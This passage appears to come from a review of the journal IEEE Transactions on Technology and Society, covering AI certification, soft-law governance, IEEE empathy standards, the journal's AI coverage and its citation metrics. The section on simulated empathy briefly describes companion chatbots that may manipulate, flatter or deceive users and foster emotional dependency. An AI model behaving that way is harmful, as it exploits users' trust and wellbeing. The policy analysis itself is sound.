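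Certification can fail in two ways. One is "symbol-substance decoupling", in which a developer gets a certificate without meeting the criteria, perhaps because the assessor relied on documents the developer supplied. Cihon and colleagues recommend repeated assessments by independent experts who gather their own evidence, along with serious consequences for failure. They also want to keep the burden of assessment low, because otherwise good developers may not apply. These aims conflict to some extent, since a thorough assessment takes more of a developer's time.

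In "means-ends decoupling", the developer meets every criterion but the programme does not achieve its purpose. A rule might require developers to train on a particular data set because it represents different groups of people well. When a better data set appears, the rule keeps them on the old one. Meeting a performance standard might also take so much extra computing power that it harms the environment. Cihon and colleagues suggest putting more weight on lasting criteria, such as ethics training for developers, and revising the technical ones as AI changes. But ethics training is further removed from what a system does, so a programme that relied on it could fail in the same way.

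They rated seven programmes and proposals, grouped by type, using public documents and three interviews. They rated self-certification of AI systems as the most feasible type but gave it a low rating for accuracy, because developers would be judging themselves. Third-party certification of organisations got a high rating for accuracy, since auditors already know how to examine a company. Third-party certification of AI systems is rated "high" in their summary table but "medium" in the text. The ratings are their own judgments, and most of the programmes had hardly begun. Malta's scheme had received no applications, Australia's was only a proposal, and IEEE was still developing its own. Finland's introductory course on AI was further along, with more than 500,000 sign-ups, but its certificate shows only that someone has completed an online course.

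### Whether soft law is enough

Marchant and Gutierrez argue for soft law in general because technology changes faster than legislatures can act, which lawyers call the pacing problem. Any organisation can start a soft law programme, revise it quickly and apply it across borders. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant adapts Churchill's remark about democracy, calling soft law possibly "the worst form of governance, except for all the others". Adam Thierer, another contributor to the special issue, goes further in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* (2022), arguing that Congress and the US agencies cannot keep up and that this is unlikely to change, so soft law is now the normal way to govern new technology.

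Gutierrez and Marchant compiled a database of 634 soft law programmes for AI from 2001 to 2019 and classified them by up to 107 variables and themes. They summarise the results in *How soft law is used in AI governance*, published by Brookings. About 90% of the programmes dated from 2017 to 2019. The public sector created 36% of the programmes, so soft law was not just a way for companies to regulate themselves. Alliances of government, companies and non-profits created another 21%.

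Only about 30% of the programmes, or roughly 190, publicly mentioned any means of enforcement or implementation, such as a committee, an internal procedure or an outside auditor. This figure could understate or overstate enforcement, because a programme may not publicise its mechanism and a committee that exists on paper may never meet. Gutierrez accepts that incentives matter most, and told Tech Monitor that organisations will "certainly" abandon a programme if enforcing it is not in their interest. That is a serious limitation, because society most needs rules where good conduct costs a company money.

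Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, was the special issue's critic of soft law. The title of Calo's short essay, "Artificial Intelligence and the Carousel of Soft Law", suggests motion without progress. Calo does not want a single comprehensive AI statute either, and calls one impossible in Stanford CIS's *Can Government Keep Up with Artificial Intelligence?* Calo proposes there to look at how AI is reshaping human experience and ask "what law and policy assumptions are broken". Legislators could then repair existing law where it no longer works. Hartzog, Richards and colleagues object to voluntary ethics more bluntly in *Against AI Half Measures*. They consider ethical principles important but "a poor substitute for laws", and want lawmakers to set substantive limits on AI.

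The two sides compare soft law with different alternatives. Marchant and Gutierrez usually compare it with having no law, because legislatures are slow, so they see a voluntary standard as better than nothing. Critics compare it with the law a legislature might pass if it did not think the problem was already being handled. Schiff and colleagues raise the same possibility, noting that companies may promote self-regulation to avoid public oversight. The database cannot settle the dispute because it records which programmes exist, but not whether anyone complied with them or whether they delayed legislation.

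The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that soft law alone cannot solve every governance problem and that it can complement hard law. They also urge organisations not to spend resources on programmes nobody intends to enforce.

### A standard for simulated empathy

People's emotional relationships with machines were among the least discussed topics in the 112 documents, though this may be partly because papers on robot ethics were excluded. Chatbots have since made these relationships a practical concern. In the TTS paper *Emulated Empathy*, McStay (2025) asks whether a soft law standard can counter the risks of software that recognises a person's emotions, responds to them and may appear to care. Such software may be easier and more pleasant to use, but it may also manipulate people, turn their inner lives into a source of profit and weaken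 their grasp of reality.

In a guest post on the subject, Andrew McStay, of Bangor University in Wales, and Vian Bakir distinguish between weak and strong empathy. Weak empathy is the ability to sense and respond to someone's emotional state, while strong empathy also involves shared feeling and moral responsibility. The danger is that a system with only weak empathy will imitate strong empathy. McStay and Bakir also ask whose interests such a system serves, which is a more intimate version of the problem of loyalty.

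IEEE has published two standards on emulated empathy, both under SSIT's standards committee. IEEE 7014, published in June 2024, covers technology that identifies, measures, responds to or simulates emotions and cognitive states. It gives developers guidance and actions for designing, deploying and retiring such systems, to protect users from "bias, abuse or exploitation". In Technology and Society's *Emulated Empathy and Ethics in Action* (2021), members of the working group explained that they did not want to prescribe one correct set of ethics for every situation, but worried that companies could use a vague standard for "ethical whitewashing". The group settled on a mixture of normative guidance and tools for self-assessment. The reasoning of Cihon and colleagues suggests that self-assessment makes a standard easier to adopt but its results less trustworthy.

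McStay's paper focuses on the narrower IEEE 7014.1, which covers general-purpose AI that companies offer as a companion, assistant or other partner. McStay contributed to the working group's article on the parent standard and chaired the group that wrote 7014.1, so he was judging the promise of a project he led. His paper appeared in June 2025, eight months before IEEE's standards board approved 7014.1, so there could not yet be any evidence of the standard's effects.

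The finished standard contains 29 recommendations, on subjects including deception, flattery, emotional dependency, the protection of children and chatbots that imitate the dead. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) lists some of the practical measures. Developers should explain to new users that the system has only weak empathy, repeat the explanation during long sessions, watch for early signs of dependency and direct people in distress to human help.

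McStay concludes in the TTS paper that soft law needs to work with regulatory safeguards. The 2026 article states more plainly that a standard has little effect until regulators give it force. They could do so by citing it in codes of practice, compliance guidance or the terms on which governments buy software.

The European Union's AI Act was still a proposal when the special issue appeared. The EU adopted it as binding law in 2024. Its obligations for general-purpose AI began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Act regulates emotion recognition, but defines it as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. A chatbot that responds to sadness in a typed message can therefore fall outside the definition. *Soft Law for Unintentional Empathy* (2025) argues that ethical standards can help fill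 such gaps because they can give developers more detailed guidance and anticipate new uses.

California's SB 243 regulates companion chatbots, and New York requires recurring reminders that the user is talking to a program that cannot feel human emotion. China has rules on AI that imitates people, according to Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions*. In June 2026 the UK government announced plans to ban "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s and to restrict similar functions in other chatbots.

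McStay thinks that a British rule confined to romance would miss most of the problem. In a 2025 survey of 1,009 UK teenagers who used AI companions, McStay and Bakir found that 78% used ChatGPT, a general-purpose product. The most common reason was to get advice, and only about 5% cited romance or sex. A broader law would have to define emotional support, and a well-funded developer could argue that its product fell just outside the definition. McStay recommends that regulators borrow the definitions in the 7014.1 standard. New York already requires companies by law to give reminders similar to the repeated explanations that the standard recommends.

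## What the journal's content and citation figures show

TTS publishes a lot besides papers on face recognition, medical software and soft law. The December 2023 issue, for example, had articles on encryption, firefighting and how people use technology to care for their dogs. The journal's records give a rough idea of how much of its content is about AI.

TTS published 112 articles, totaling 1,092 pages, in its first sixteen issues, from 2020 to 2023, according to *Celebrating the First Four Years of IEEE TTS*. That is about 28 articles a year, including editorials. IEEE Xplore, the publisher's online library, generates index terms for the articles. It assigned "ethics" to 37 articles and "AI" to 36, or about a third each. It assigned "law" to 18, "COVID-19" to 12, and "facial recognition" and "machine learning" to 10 each. These counts overlap because an article can have several terms.

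Journal Metrics' *Journal decision profile* (2026), which uses the free research database OpenAlex, gives a lower estimate. It places 35 of the journal's 201 works from 2021 to 2024, or 17%, under the topic "Ethics and Social Impacts of AI". No other topic has more than six. The share is lower partly because about a fifth of the 201 works are covers, contents pages and other items that aren't articles, and because papers on AI in healthcare and on biometric identification come under separate topics.

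In January 2024, the journal's two most cited articles in Scopus, Elsevier's citation database, were about biometrics, bias and face recognition. That description fits two papers from 2020, the survey by Drozdowski and colleagues and the skin tone experiment by Krishnapriya and colleagues.

The journal also published 11 special issues in those four years, some of which grew out of conferences and outside research projects. Its subjects in any year therefore depend partly on which guest editors volunteer.

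### AI titles in 2025 and 2026

The more recent count below is based on the contents lists in IEEE SSIT's *2025 Issues* (2025) and those IEEE SSIT published for the first two issues of 2026. It leaves out editorials, notices and obituaries. A paper counts as an AI paper if its title contains "AI", "GenAI", "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "deep learning" or "large language models".

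| Issue | Papers | AI papers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 8 | 3 |
| June 2025 | 7 | 4 |
| September 2025 | 8 | 4 |
| December 2025 | 11 | 5 |
| March 2026 | 6 | 4 |
| June 2026 | 5 | 2 |

By this rule, 16 of the 34 papers in 2025 were about AI, as were 6 of the 11 in the first half of 2026. The rule misses some papers, including four from 2025: McStay's "Emulated Empathy" and papers on deepfakes, software that reads workers' facial expressions, and the future of work under automation. Adding those four brings the 2025 total to 20.

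AI papers probably make up a larger share of the journal than they did in 2020–2023, but index terms and titles measure that share differently. None of the seven papers in the December 2023 issue would count as an AI paper by title, although one was about smart assistants for older people with cognitive decline.

Generative AI is more prominent in the editorials than in the research. Three of the five editorials in the first half of 2026 name it in their titles. Only two of the 45 papers do, both from 2025. One is about how students used it in a law assignment, and the other is about whether it could improve the look of electricity infrastructure. Another paper, from 2026, uses large language models to help sort social science data into groups. Research papers take longer to write and review than editorials, so more such papers may follow.

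### "Extraction by Design" and the future of work

Work has also become a larger theme. Five of the eleven papers in the December 2025 issue belong to a special issue called "Extraction by Design—AI, Value, and the Future of Work". (IEEE SSIT's *Browse Recent Transactions on Technology and Society Contents* (2026) misdates it to December 2026.)

In their editorial, James, Schiff and colleagues (2025) define extraction as the deliberate removal of economic, social or creative value from people and nature, often without consent or payment and for the profit of others. One of their main examples is the use of books to train AI. Anthropic bought millions of second-hand books, cut them up, scanned them and recycled the remains. It also took seven million pirated books from online databases. A California court accepted the scanning as fair use, an exception to copyright, but not the use of the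 pirated files. The company later agreed to pay the writers whose books were pirated. James and colleagues object to the scanning too, and note that public discussion of it soon faded as attention moved to the payments.

They compare the word "intelligence" with "energy". People who buy energy rarely think about the mining, shipping and pollution behind it. Similarly, people who use an AI product may not think about the writers and other workers whose knowledge went into it.

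James and colleagues see the same pressures in workplaces and education. They argue that employers and governments are adopting AI quickly, even where there is evidence of privacy violations or exaggerated savings. They say teachers have to choose between returning to less effective ways of assessing students and accepting that a qualification no longer shows that a student has developed the skills for complex mental work. They support these claims in the editorial with citations and examples, most of them about harm, and write little about workers who benefit from AI.

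For a paper in the special issue, McCullough and colleagues asked apprentices in a Texas trade union about "smart" hand tools, which have sensors that record how a worker uses them. The apprentices thought their jobs were safe from automation and that the tools might make work safer, but they worried most that managers could use the data to monitor them.

Wiese and colleagues analysed millions of job advertisements from 2018 to 2023. Employers were most likely to ask for skills in AI ethics when hiring computer and information research scientists, and for skills in AI governance when hiring financial specialists. Wiese and colleagues caution that a skill named in an advertisement may reveal little about the ethical difficulties of the job.

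The other three papers are mainly discussion and argument. One reports on a 2023 workshop about Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In another, researchers led by Australia's national science agency call for more social scientists and humanities scholars in AI development. The third is about online harassment and the future of feminist speech.

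All six guest editors co-wrote the workshop report, and Schiff also co-wrote the study of job advertisements. As with the soft law issue, the editors had a stake in the work they introduced.

### Indexing and the two citation averages

Authors and universities often compare journals by two citation averages, the Impact Factor and CiteScore. A journal must be in Clarivate's Web of Science to get an Impact Factor and in Scopus to get a CiteScore. TTS entered Scopus in November 2025, with coverage back to the first issue, as reported in IEEE SSIT's *IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society — Elsevier* (2025).

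After Scopus, Web of Science also accepted the journal, placing it in the Emerging Sources Citation Index. IEEE SSIT announced this a month after the Scopus decision, which implies December 2025, but IEEE (2026) dates the acceptance to 2026. Clarivate's editors check journals for this index against 24 quality criteria, which fewer than 20% of submitted journals meet.

On 1 July 2026, Michael and Roussos (2026), in *IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society Achieves Top-Tier Global Metrics*, announced an Impact Factor of 5.9 and a CiteScore of 10.5. Both are for 2025, and IEEE (2026) explains how the two companies calculate them:

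- **Impact Factor:** citations in 2025 to articles from 2023 and 2024, divided by the number of those articles.
- **CiteScore:** citations in 2022–2025 to peer-reviewed articles from 2022–2025, divided by the number of those articles.

An Impact Factor of 5.9 means that articles from 2023 and 2024 received an average of about six citations during 2025. CiteScore is usually higher because it counts four years of citations, so the gap between the two figures does not mean that TTS does better in Scopus. According to SSIT's announcement, Web of Science covers articles published after 2023, so it is unclear how Clarivate treated the 2023 articles in calculating the Impact Factor.

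The much-cited papers of 2020 and the 2021 papers on AI principles and certification are too old to count towards the journal's current CiteScore or Impact Factor. The 2022 paper on the inspection of BS-Net counts towards the CiteScore but not the Impact Factor.

In a small journal, one highly cited paper can raise the average number of citations per paper a lot. If a journal publishes 50 papers in two years and each receives 3 citations the next year, the average is 3. If one of those papers receives another 100 citations, the average rises to 250 ÷ 50 = 5, although the other 49 still have 3 each. In a journal with 1,000 such papers, the same 100 citations would raise the average only to 3.1.

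TTS is much closer in size to the first journal. OpenAlex lists 109 works from 2023 and 2024, including covers and contents pages. One or two popular articles could account for much of the 5.9, and the figure could fall once those articles are more than two years old.

Some evidence suggests that the citations are more widely spread. Journal Metrics calculated that 66 of the 201 works from 2021 to 2024 were among the most cited 10% worldwide for their type, year and subfield. The median work had 2.11 times the citations expected for comparable work, and a few very popular papers cannot raise a median much. These figures are approximate because the 201 works include covers and contents pages.

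Journal Metrics also calculates a two-year average of 4.2, using a formula like the Impact Factor's. Databases differ in which citations they find, and counting covers and contents pages as works may also lower the average. If these pages make up a fifth of the works and nobody cites them, leaving them out would raise the average to about 5.3.

### The "top 5%" claim

Michael and Roussos also write that the Impact Factor puts TTS "in the top 5% of tracked publications in its field". IEEE (2026), in its list of titles for August 2026, puts TTS in the first quartile, the top 25% of a category. Neither source names the field or category it used, and a journal's rank can change considerably from one subject category to another.

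Journal Metrics ranks TTS 403rd of 6,918 social science journals, in the top 6%. This makes the claim plausible but does not confirm it, because the ranking uses different citation data and categories.

The choice of field matters because researchers in some fields cite recent papers far more often than those in others. *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory*, a leading journal for the mathematics behind digital communication, has an Impact Factor of only 2.6 and is in the third quartile. Clarivate's Journal Citation Indicator adjusts for these differences, and the average for a field is 1. TTS has a score of 1.53.

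### Other venues for research on AI ethics

*IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* also dates from 2020. According to the IEEE Signal Processing Society, it publishes work on the theories and methods of AI and considers work on applications. Two of its five sponsors, the Computer Society and the Robotics and Automation Society, also co-sponsor TTS. A paper on a new method for scoring X-rays would fit the AI journal, while a study of whether a hospital should rely on those scores would fit TTS.

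The table gives IEEE's figures for these two journals and SSIT's magazine.

| | TTS | *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* | *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact Factor | 5.9 | None | 2.8 |
| CiteScore | 10.5 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| Journal Citation Indicator | 1.53 | None | 0.37 |
| Access | Hybrid | Hybrid | Subscribers only |

In a hybrid journal such as TTS, authors can pay to make their articles free to everyone, and the rest are for subscribers. OpenAlex estimates that TTS charges about $2,645 for this. SSIT membership includes access to the whole journal.

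TTS has about twice the magazine's Impact Factor and three times its CiteScore. These figures are weak evidence about which has more influence outside universities, because a magazine may have many readers who never write research papers.

Much of the research on AI ethics appears at conferences. The two best known, which both began in 2018, are the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) runs FAccT and founded AIES with the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. FAccT concentrates on the fairness and accountability of automated systems, while AIES covers the ethics of AI more generally. Both attract computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists.

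In computer science, a paper at a major conference is a full peer-reviewed publication and often carries as much weight as a journal article. Conference reviewers work to a fixed timetable, so authors get a decision by a known date but have fewer chances to revise than at a journal such as TTS. Buolamwini and Gebru presented their 2018 study at the first FAccT conference, which then had a different name. Clarivate calculates Impact Factors only for journals, so comparing venues by that measure leaves out both conferences.

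*AI & Society*, a Springer journal, is more than thirty years older than TTS. Both journals are hybrid and interdisciplinary, but *AI & Society* concentrates on AI and publishes more on philosophy, culture and the arts. Journal Metrics lists *Big Data & Society* and *Ethics and Information Technology* among the journals most comparable to TTS. An author who wants to reach engineers may prefer TTS for its connection to IEEE.

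### Influence outside research

Citation averages are poor evidence that research has led to better designs or policies. An engineer who changes a product after reading a paper does not raise its citation count. Citation counts also include citations that criticize a paper, as when Bowyer and colleagues cited Hashemi and Hall.

A breakdown of citations to TTS by source could show how much engineering journals cite it, though not whether engineers act on what they read. Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports* (2025) gives such a breakdown for *Technology in Society*, a separate journal with a similar name. The most citations came from the journal itself (498), followed by *Sustainability* (317).

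By the end of 2023, TTS had more than 1,000 downloads in each of 24 countries, with the most in the United States, India and China. These totals include downloads by readers who never publish, but they do not show how many readers were engineers, government officials or students.

References to TTS papers in technical standards, laws or purchasing rules would be better evidence, as would interviews with the engineers who are supposed to use the research. But a connection between a paper and a standard may not show that the paper persuaded anyone, because the same person may have worked on both, as McStay did with IEEE 7014.1.
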